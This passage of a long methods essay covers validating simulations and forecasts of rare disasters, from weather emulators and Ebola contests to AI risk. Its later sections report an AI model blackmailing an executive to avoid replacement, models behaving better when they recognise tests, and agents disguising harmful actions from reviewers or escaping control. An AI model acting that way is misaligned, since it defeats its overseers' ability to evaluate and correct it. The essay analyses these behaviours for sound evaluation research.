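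*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated temperatures against observed ones. For each day of that record-hot summer, a machine learning emulator simulated the following 15 days 7,424 times. Observed land temperatures fell outside the range of the European weather centre's 50 physics-based forecasts 5.8% of the time, but outside the emulator's range only 0.6% of the time. On 30% of the world's land, the emulator's extremes also lay outside what a curve fitted to the 50 forecasts would predict.

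A larger set of forecasts covers a wider range, so each set should be compared with a perfect set of the same size, meaning one for which reality is statistically just like another member. Reality would fall outside the range of a perfect set of n members in 2 cases out of n + 1. For 50 members that is 3.9%, not far from the 5.8% observed. For 7,424 members it is 0.03%, and reality fell outside the emulator's range more than twenty times as often. Some of the excess may come from choosing an exceptional summer, and the miss rate is uncertain because a single summer contains few independent heat waves. The emulator covers much more of what happens than 50 forecasts do, but the probabilities it gives to the most extreme outcomes are probably still too low.

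Other recent work mostly checks emulators against simulations. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) reports that an emulator closely matched the rain and wind of a detailed storm model up to one-in-a-million extremes, using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers an emulator towards hot and dry months, then checks the estimated probabilities against about ten million unsteered samples. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for tropical cyclones, using importance sampling.

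Emulators have done less well in comparisons with real weather. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six emulators on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. They beat physics-based systems on several standard measures but generally caught fewer heat extremes than the European centre's model, largely because many smooth out the peaks. Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*, also consider it unclear how well AI models extrapolate to events unlike any in their training data. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (November 2026) noted a lack of systematic studies of how well emulators represent uncertainty in the climate.

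### Small errors in the equations

All these methods rely on a model that is slightly wrong. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that a slight error in a model's equations can be enough to ruin its probabilities. Forecast errors in chaotic systems are usually blamed on imperfect measurements of the starting state, so forecasters run the model from many slightly different starts, which works only if the equations are right.

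Their example was a fish population, and a simple version of it shows the problem. Let x be the population as a share of the most the pond could hold. The model and the truth differ by half a per cent in one number:

Model: next x = 4x(1 − x)

Truth: next x = 3.98x(1 − x)

Suppose we know that the population x starts between 0.299 and 0.301. After one step, the two equations nearly agree. After six steps, the model puts the population between 0.26 and 0.39, but it is really between 0.58 and 0.69. The forecaster gives the true range zero probability, even after allowing for uncertainty about the starting value. In Frigg and Smith's story, a forecaster who offers bets at the model's odds goes bankrupt.

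The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that an example like this shows little about climate models. Climate scientists ask how long-run averages respond to more carbon dioxide. A model can be good at that even if it is useless for predicting the weather on a given day in 2080 from today's weather, which climate scientists don't try to do. The fish pond supports the philosophers on this point, because the largest possible population is 1 under the model's equation and 0.995 under the true one. The model's small error therefore causes only a small error in that answer.

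Probabilities from imperfect models may still be useful, but researchers have to find out for each quantity how much a plausible error in the model would change the answer. O'Reilly and colleagues tested this using records from models with different equations. They found that the damage from model error was modest for summer temperature, but that the ranges were too narrow. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues warn that their rainfall figures may be overconfident because they come from a single model. PreventionWeb's *On the reliability of estimated return periods for climate extremes* gives the same warning about large ensembles in general.

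*Escape from Model-Land* (Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, 2019) distinguishes routine forecasting from extrapolation to conditions never seen before. Weather forecasters make the same type of forecast every day, so they can learn from a long archive when to distrust their models. Someone using a model to extrapolate has no such archive and must rely more on expert judgment about what the model leaves out.

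### Four invented Ebola outbreaks

Many groups published forecasts during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. Afterwards it was hard to tell whose method had worked best, because the groups had used different data, dates and regions. The US National Institutes of Health therefore led a contest on simulated outbreaks, the RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge, from September to December 2015. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

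An agent-based model of Liberia generated the outbreaks. According to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, its builders had used data on where people lived, how they moved and where the clinics were, and the model had reproduced key features of the real epidemic. The organisers then degraded the output with missing records, late reports and misleading statements to imitate a crisis. In a companion paper also titled *The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge*, Ajelli, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe how they imitated the way officials had collected and shared data.

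Sixteen academic groups and government agencies formed eight teams with different models. The teams made forecasts at five points in each of four outbreaks, for 140 targets in total, including weekly cases, the date of the peak and the final number infected. The data got worse from the first outbreak to the third, and public health measures eventually controlled all three. In the fourth, the data were poor and the measures failed.

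The table shows the average percentage error in forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the eight models, with more weight for those that had been accurate so far:

| Outbreak | Typical model | Best single model | Combined forecast | Simple extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good data | 24% | 10% | 9% | 31% |
| 2: intermediate data | 48% | 27% | 40% | 37% |
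| 3: poor data | 63% | 36% | 46% | 124% |
| 4: poor data, uncontrolled | 24% | 15% | 13% | 35% |
| All four | 40% | 30% | 27% | 57% |

Over all four outbreaks taken together, the combined forecast beat every individual model. In the second and third outbreaks, at least one model did better than the combined forecast, but nobody could have known beforehand which one. More complicated models were not more accurate. Two of the three best models and the worst model each had only two adjustable parameters.

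Errors rose across the first three outbreaks as the data got worse, but the epidemics also became more complex, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Researchers got better evidence by fitting the model that had generated the outbreaks to its own degraded data, without knowing the true settings. Its average error was still 24%, hardly better than the combined forecast, so the degraded data would have limited even a forecaster with the right equations.

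In the fourth outbreak, errors in the reports made the epidemic appear to be declining while it was still growing. Most teams wrongly predicted that it would peak during the contest, and their typical error in the date of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three outbreaks. Yet their forecasts of weekly cases were among the most accurate of the contest in percentage terms. An organiser who scored only these short-term forecasts would have missed the error about the peak, which mattered most to a health ministry.

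The teams were also overconfident. Their ranges were supposed to have a 50% chance of containing each weekly count, but contained it only 39% of the time on average.

Each of the four outbreaks was a single run, so luck affected the teams' scores. Viboud and colleagues suggest that future contests could use many runs of each scenario, though this would mean much more work for the teams. Using many runs would be easier with AI forecasters, such as the language models that Merrill and colleagues tested on simulated epidemics.

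*Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* reuses the contest's four simulated outbreaks to test new ways of combining forecasts. *A multi-method study evaluating the inference of compartmental model parameters* sets up the epidemic equivalent of a perfect-model test. It simulates an Irish town person by person, changes one behaviour, such as how much people isolate, and fits a much simpler model to the result to see how its parameters shift. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* adds simulated epidemics to real data to cover plausible disease behaviour that the real data lack.

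### Ebola forecasts in real outbreaks

In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) evaluated the weekly forecasts they had published for part of Sierra Leone during the West African epidemic. Their best model was well calibrated one or two weeks ahead and increasingly unreliable after that. This fits the contest, where the teams' early forecasts of a simulated outbreak's final size were off by a factor of several.

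*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from experts and two mathematical models near the end of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 40 interviews, 15 experts gave probabilities that the number of cases in a health zone would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20 in the following month. The models estimated probabilities for the same events. Overall, the experts' average forecast and the models had similar Brier scores, and no expert was consistently better than the rest.

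Combining forecasts helped only in some cases. The average of the experts was more reliable than any one expert, and adding the models improved forecasts of whether a zone would have at least two cases. But for zones outside the main survey, which the experts could add at their own choice, the experts alone did better than the experts and models combined. Combining forecasts helps when their errors offset each other, which is less likely if one source lacks information that the other has.

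The experts also tended to overestimate the chance of two or more cases and underestimate the chance of 20 or more, an error that matters for rare events. In January 2020, they gave a zero probability of 20 or more cases in the city of Beni, which went on to have 22. The study used the Brier score, which penalizes such an error far less than the log score would have.

Munday and colleagues note that the outbreak was already fading, so most of the answers were "no", which makes the questions about high thresholds look easy. The study also can't show whether experts or models would forecast better at the start of an epidemic, when good forecasts would help governments most.

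### CovidSim and the Scenario Modeling Hub

CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown in March 2020. Edeling and colleagues later tested how much its results depended on its 940 input parameters (*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, 2021). They found that 19 parameters mattered most, and that the model magnified uncertainty about these by up to 300% in its output.

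Exponential growth makes this kind of magnification hard to avoid. If each infected person infects two others, ten generations multiply the cases by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the true number is 2.1, which is 5% higher, the cases multiply by about 1,668, which is 63% more. Any simulation of AI in which progress speeds up further progress will magnify errors in the same way, and its builders will usually know their inputs less precisely than epidemiologists do.

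Edeling and colleagues also concluded that allowing for uncertain parameters was not enough, because the model's structure and the assumed policies were uncertain as well. The best-known Ebola projection shows why assumed policies need separate treatment. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January if nobody did more to stop the disease. The whole epidemic had fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The projection described a world without the international response that it helped to bring about, so the final count can't show whether it was right about that world.

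From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same written scenarios, which specified conditions such as vaccination and new variants. Howerton and colleagues (2023) evaluated nearly 1.8 million of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*. A projection could miss because its scenario didn't come true or because the models were wrong about what would follow from it. To separate these two sources of error, they compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened and focused particularly on periods when the assumptions were close to reality.

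The scenarios stayed close to what happened for 22 weeks on average, until a variant appeared that nobody had anticipated. During those periods, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. This is good evidence that the models represented the epidemic well enough to be useful for several months, but also that the people who wrote the scenarios could not foresee the events that mattered most after that.

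Lifland's estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait are conditional in the same way, so the company dropping the rule after a month would not prove them wrong. If the company keeps the rule, the hub's method could usefully test how well the model describes what happens, but it would not test the policy's effect.

### What AI risk shares with weather and disease

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. Epidemic modellers can check their forecasts against Ebola outbreaks, which have occurred every one to two years on average since 1976, and influenza, which returns every winter. Climate projections take much longer to check, but climate models are based on physical laws that scientists have tested independently, and forecasters use the same kind of model to predict next week's weather. Epidemic models include quantities that doctors can measure in patients, such as the 9.4-day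 average incubation period that Funk and colleagues used for Ebola.

Some parts of AI risk are similar. AI agents already take enormous numbers of actions, and a company can count how many are harmful. If the toy company's rate is 1 in 10,000, a careful audit of a million actions should find about 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. The company can also plant 1,000 harmful actions and count how many the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses 10%, the standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point. Modellers can also check a simulation against real failures that happen often, such as successful scams or minor security breaches.

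These measurements go out of date faster than measurements of a virus's incubation period, because a company may replace its AI model within months and the new model can have different faults. Unlike a virus, an agent may also behave differently when it detects an audit. An audit of ordinary work may contain no situation in which an agent could gain much by deceiving its reviewer, so the measured rate may not apply to the cases that matter most.

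The later steps towards a global catastrophe have even less to support them. Nobody has measured how often an agent that escapes control can acquire enough resources to resist shutdown, or how governments would respond if it did. No physical law constrains the answers, and there is no previous catastrophe to compare with the whole chain of events. Hydrologists could reject a simulated Amazon flood because they knew what real ones look like, but two AI researchers who read the same simulated takeover may disagree about whether any of it could happen.

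A model of AI risk can therefore have well-measured early steps and guesses for the rest. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives a figure only as reliable as the guesses. It would be more informative to treat the unmeasured steps as scenarios, as the hub did with new variants, and report the risk under each one. Researchers could then test the measured steps against real incidents, and readers who disagree about how governments would respond could see how much that disagreement changes the result.

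## Judging whether a simulated result holds in the real world

Suppose an adviser reads that the toy company's better reviewer cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and urges real AI companies to adopt one like it. The advice is sound only if three premises are true:

1. The simulator's answer is correct for the simulator.
2. The effect does not depend on features that only the simulator has.
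3. Real catastrophes share the features that the effect does depend on.

The same premises, with "skill" in place of "effect", lead from a forecaster's good score in a game to good judgment about AI.

### Testing the premises

Researchers can check whether an answer is correct for the simulator using only a computer. Enough runs will average out chance, but they won't reveal a bug. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that some published findings from agent-based models turned out to be the result of software errors. Researchers can check for bugs by comparing the program's output with a formula when one exists for a simple case, as it does for the toy company.

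Researchers can test whether an effect depends on a simulator's peculiarities by changing them. If the toy company's agents take harmful actions ten times as often, the better reviewer still roughly halves the risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%. If harmful actions are a hundred times as common, the risk falls only from 63% to 39%, because even the better reviewer will often miss at least one. So the halving doesn't depend on the exact rate of harmful actions, as long as missed ones are rare. Merrill and colleagues checked their forecasting result in a similar way, and found the Freeciv pattern again in simulated epidemics and in measles records.

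A simulator cannot show whether real catastrophes share the features its results depend on. Real catastrophes might all come from actions that an AI agent has deliberately disguised. If both reviewers miss every disguised action, the one that did better in every simulated comparison would still prevent no real catastrophes. A researcher who thinks of disguise can add it to the simulator, but only evidence about real agents can show how common it is.

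### Verifying a model of an open system

Earth scientists argued about this problem in the early 1990s, when modellers were calling their computer models "verified" or "validated". These included models used to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied that nobody can verify a model of a natural system.

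Their argument starts with someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete. We can prove that one thing follows from another only in a closed system, where nothing outside can interfere. A groundwater model is never closed, because it depends on measurements that are always incomplete and on further assumptions to interpret them. When its prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main idea or in one of those assumptions.

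A successful prediction doesn't settle the matter either. Finding the speaker at home doesn't prove that it is raining, since there are other reasons to stay in. In the same way, different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out. Two versions of the toy company show how much this can matter:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
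| Harmful actions the reviewer misses | 10% | 100% |
| Annual risk with the reviewer | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Annual risk without the reviewer | 9.5% | 1.0% |

We could not distinguish A from B using a record of catastrophes at companies with reviewers, however long the record, even though the reviewer prevents about nine-tenths of the risk at one company and none at the other.

Oreskes and colleagues were also sceptical of the usual safeguard, which is to fit a model to half the data and test it on the rest. The model usually does badly on the test, the modellers adjust it, and the second half of the data becomes part of the fitting. They cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater predictions against later events, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. Matches with observations make a model more credible, especially when the observations are varied, but the support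 is always partial. They still consider models valuable, mainly as guides to further research.

### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) thinks modellers should test the narrower hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than ask whether observations confirm the model. They usually know from the start that a model is false, because they deliberately simplify it, so asking whether observations confirm it makes little sense. It can also be dangerous, since users may come to trust everything a "confirmed" model produces.

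Parker defines a model's adequacy for a purpose in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in a certain way, under certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. The second definition matters more for policy, and it covers more than how well the model matches the world. An accurate model can be inadequate because its users can't understand it or because their method gives it bad starting data. A model can also be adequate for one purpose and not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

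Evaluators can directly test whether a model is adequate for predicting a wind farm's output. But they can't wait for a nuclear reactor to leak to find out whether a model predicts where the radioactive material will go. They can test that model indirectly, on other materials in other places, though good results on flat land are weak evidence about a reactor among hills.

Oreskes and colleagues objected to the phrase "adequate for a given purpose" in 1994. The repository's modellers had used it to mean adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. Under Parker's account, evaluators must spell out what would count as success, but somebody still has to choose the purpose. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that the standard can work poorly when the people who produce data are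 not the people who use them. The same problem could arise with simulations if, for example, a ministry set its inspection budget using a model that a research group had built to test forecasters.

Parker's approach is more useful for simulated worlds because it shows researchers what to test next. If they want to test a judge, they can partly check the simulator by comparing its ranking of forecasters with results on real questions. The correlation between ForecastBench-Sim and ForecastBench, for example, was 0.43. But Oreskes and colleagues' warning about rival explanations applies here too, since general capability may account for much of that correlation.

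A simulator can test a policy only if it correctly models how the policy works, which is where companies A and B differ. A few real companies could install the reviewer and count what it catches, but nobody can run a comparable trial of how rival governments would respond to a treaty.

No direct test can show whether a simulated rate of catastrophe matches the real one. Parker advises evaluators in this position to consider an easier purpose that still interests them, such as showing what could happen. A simulated takeover that begins in a payroll system may reveal a weakness worth fixing, even if nobody can say how likely that route is. Parker accepts as "an unfortunate epistemic reality" that evaluators may sometimes be unable to establish that a model is adequate for any purpose they care about.

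### When the model's own failure is the larger risk

For very small probabilities, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the number it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about the safety of particle accelerators. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

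P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

In one example, a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The reader's overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

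The toy company shows the same effect. Suppose its managers buy an excellent reviewer that misses only 0.1% of harmful actions, which brings the annual risk down to 0.01%. Now add a 1-in-200 chance that the reviewer is blind to every harmful action for the whole year, perhaps because an update broke it. In a blind year the risk is 9.52%, so the overall risk is

0.995 × 0.01% + 0.005 × 9.52% ≈ 0.058%

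This is nearly six times the original figure, and about five-sixths of it comes from blind years. Making the reviewer ten times as accurate in normal years would only reduce the total to 0.049%. Planting a few harmful actions every week to see whether the reviewer catches them would work much better. If that limited any blindness to a week, the risk would fall to about 0.011%. This assumes that a reviewer blind to real harmful actions is also blind to planted ones.

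The correction matters only when the original estimate is very low. For the ordinary reviewer, which misses 10%, the same chance of blindness raises the risk from 1.00% to 1.04%.

Even careful arguments can be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors in theory, in the model and in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying theory and knew the stakes, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

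In another case, from accelerator physics, a safety analysis put the risk of a certain disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The experts had missed a flaw in the argument, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Two researchers noticed it after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean danger.

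Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown flaw in an estimate of one in a billion is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because nearly any alternative estimate would be higher. Some might object that this argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper, saying that even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

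A simulation of AI development is far more likely to be flawed than an argument in particle physics. Suppose a simulation gives a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, but a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that it leaves out something important, and would put the risk at 1% if it does. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 0.9%. Practically all of that comes from the 1% figure, which the forecaster estimated without the simulator, so running the simulator another million times would barely change the answer.

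### Language-model agents as stand-ins for people

Many simulated worlds use language models to play voters, officials or crowds, which adds the assumption that the models behave like the people they represent. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies to see how researchers had checked this assumption. In 15, the only check was subjective, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to the researchers, paid raters or another language model. About half of the studies compared their results with something external and objective, which the reviewers consider progress.

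Even then, researchers often checked the wrong thing. Some wanted to know how a platform's algorithm affects its users, but tested whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg argue that they should have tested behaviour, such as what people share and how they respond to what they see. A language model's training data also include social science literature, so when its agents reproduce a famous result, they may be repeating what was in that data.

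In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared 12 open models with people, using 9,115 runs of well-known experiments. In one experiment, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. People typically start by contributing about half and give less as the game goes on. Of the eleven models with results, eight started at a human level, but none ended at one. This is a serious fault in a simulation of a crisis because the interesting events come late.

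Some results depended on details that should not matter. Listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf tested many changes like this, which present the same information differently, and found that they shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to what the agents were told or how they were set up, such as a moralised description of the game or a shorter memory, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111.

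Bin Tareaf altered the rewards in a bargaining game to test whether language models were reasoning or relying on memory. One player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. In the altered version, a player who refuses gets 40 points, so one who wants the most points should refuse any lower offer. Only one model used 40 points as its cutoff, and it was the only one specifically trained to reason. Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies currently support only exploratory claims. However, the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger ones might do better.

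Other work has found closer agreement on averages. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites studies in which language models reproduced human fairness and reciprocity in simple games, but says it is unclear how well they do in more complex settings. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that the main effects in one simulation correlated at 0.915 with those in a human experiment, although the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found human-like cooperation in groups whose individual members did not behave like humans. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates published experiments with AI agents as participants, found that the agents did not fully match human behavior.

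A simulation can greatly underestimate the rate of a rare disaster if its simulated people vary too little. As a rough calculation, suppose a leader starts a war only if their recklessness is at least three standard deviations above the mean, which is true of about 1 person in 740. If simulated leaders have the right average recklessness but a twentieth of the real variance, the same threshold is more than 13 of their standard deviations above the mean. No realistic number of runs would produce such a leader, so the simulated world would look safe.

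### AI systems that recognise tests

When AI agents play AI agents, they don't need to resemble people, and the model in the sandbox may be the same one a company plans to use. But the model has to behave in the sandbox as it would outside, and it might not if it can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Both models and humans found it easier to spot tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat.

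Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The model's own conclusion determined which group a run fell into, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated.

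These figures show how badly a sandbox could mislead. Suppose an agent does harm in 55.1% of situations that it believes are real and 6.5% of those it believes are tests, and that it recognises the sandbox 80% of the time. The measured rate of harm will be

0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% ≈ 16%

Outside the simulation, where the agent correctly believes that everything is real, the rate is 55%. Ten thousand more simulated runs would only make the 16% estimate more precise.

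Comparisons between policies can also be misleading. Suppose researchers add an inspector whose only effect on the agent is to make the sandbox look more like a test, so the agent now recognises it as one 90% of the time. Measured harm falls to about 11%, and the useless inspector appears to have prevented nearly a third of the harm. Forking both runs from the same saved state doesn't remove this error, because only one branch has the inspector.

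Researchers could add a placebo inspector that looks the same as the real one but has no power to stop anything, and credit the real one only with the reduction in harm beyond what the placebo achieves. They could also build sandboxes from records of real work, measure how often agents recognise them as sandboxes under each policy, and compare common minor failures in the sandbox with those in real use. If an agent cuts corners in 5% of real tasks but in none of the matching sandbox tasks, the absence of serious harm in the sandbox is very weak evidence that the agent would cause none in real use.

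### A checking procedure

Researchers should begin by writing down what result would count as failure, much as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend that people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, they might declare that their test of forecasters has failed if its scores don't correlate with accuracy on real questions. They also need enough forecasters to detect a correlation if there is one. If the true correlation is 0.5, they need about 29 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. With only six, they couldn't tell whether a poor result meant that the test was bad or that the sample was too small. If they adjust the simulator after a failure, they need new data for the next test.

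The next check is to repeat the result in an unrelated simulator. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective protection against error, but shared flaws weaken it. If two simulators each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If half of that 10% comes from a shared source, such as the same language model or the same theory of how companies behave, the chance rises to about 5%. A strategy game and an epidemic model are therefore a better check on each other than two strategy games are.

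Researchers should compare forecasters' scores in the simulation with their scores on real questions that have resolved, including some about unlikely events, and allow for differences in general capability. If the simulation reveals a specific pattern of error, they can look for the same pattern in historical data, as Merrill and colleagues did with measles. To check a result about a policy, they may be able to make a rough comparison between companies that adopted a rule earlier and those that adopted it later.

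Checking against precursors and near misses is the closest we can come to testing the path to catastrophe. Karger and colleagues suggest using clusters of early warning signs in which each sign correlates strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other signs, so that each adds information. They warn that these signs help only if they are in fact precursors of the outcome. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that predicts rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones.

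Near misses would distinguish company A from company B. Both should average one catastrophe in about 100 years of operation, but A's reviewer should catch about nine harmful actions in that time and B's should catch none. If 100 companies kept honest records for a single year and none reported a catch, that would be strong evidence against A's model, which gives that result a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Nine catches would rule out B's model, but they would not show that the reviewer can catch an agent that is trying to deceive it, which needs a separate test.

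### Simulations as aids to reasoning

A simulator that fails these checks as a predictor may still help people think. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for about 16 months with a university's emergency team on simulations of up to 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony. They started with scenarios the team could check against reality, which helped build trust. The simulations didn't forecast any particular emergency, but they influenced how the university trained volunteers, planned evacuations and arranged its infrastructure.

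The later WhatIf system let five preparedness professionals change a simulated evacuation while it ran and compare the results. When agents did something unexpected, the professionals asked why, and sometimes found that their plan depended on an assumption they had never discussed. They also found weaknesses they had not noticed. Five people at one university are too few to show how often this happens, and finding more weaknesses doesn't prove the revised plan would save lives. A useful trial would give some planning teams the simulation and others an ordinary tabletop exercise, then have outside experts judge the plans without knowing which team wrote them.

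*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, defends very simple models on similar grounds. Schelling's segregation model isolates a mechanism that readers can look for elsewhere, even though it doesn't describe any real city accurately. Adding realistic conversation to such a model may make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

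This use is risky too, because a vivid simulation can strengthen a mistaken belief. Oreskes and colleagues therefore recommend using models to challenge existing ideas instead of confirming them. The safest findings are those that people can verify without the simulator. For example, a company can check whether its engineers could really revoke an AI agent's passwords. But a government deciding whether to spend money on inspectors or secure data centres needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, so the simulation has to get the size of the effects right.

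## When forecasters and policies are tuned to the simulator

Even a good simulator can become misleading once people use its scores to choose forecasters and policies. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in statistics will "tend to collapse" once people use it to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports. This idea is now familiar as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

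Goodhart's law can affect a simulated world in three ways. Someone who picks the best of many noisy results may just be picking the luckiest. A search for good policies may find one that exploits an error in the simulator. Forecasters may also learn the habits of the people who build the worlds and write the questions.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a related taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, as with lucky results. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between the measure and the goal no longer holds at extreme scores, which often happens when a policy exploits a bug. Learning an author's habits is mostly causal Goodhart, because the clue predicts the answer without causing it. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when somebody games the measure on purpose.

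### The luckiest of a hundred policies

Suppose a company tests 100 oversight policies that all have the same true risk of catastrophe, 1% a year. It gives each policy 1,000 runs, so a policy averages ten catastrophes. Any one policy has only about a 1% chance of showing three or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0101)^100 ≈ 64%

The best policy will typically show about three catastrophes, an apparent risk of 0.3%. The company would conclude that it had found a way to cut the risk by 70%. The reduction would be statistically significant on a standard test, unless the test was corrected for the other 99 policies.

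The illusion grows with the number of policies and shrinks with the number of runs:

| Policies tested | Runs for each | Catastrophes under the best policy | Its apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 or 6 | about 0.55% |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 3 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 0.1% or less |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 76 | about 0.76% |

The company can detect the mistake by running the winner another 1,000 times with new random numbers. It should expect ten catastrophes again, and this check adds only 1% to the computing.

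Luck can also hide a policy that works. If one of the 100 policies halves the risk, it will have the lowest count outright only about one time in six. The company would do better to give the ten policies with the lowest counts 10,000 new runs each, which would double the total computing. Those ten would include the good policy about 70% of the time, and it should then have about 50 catastrophes in the new runs, compared with about 100 for each of the others.

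Luck affects forecasting competitions in the same way. Among 30 equally good forecasters, the winner will on average score about two standard errors better than the group mean, and most of that lead should disappear in new games.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

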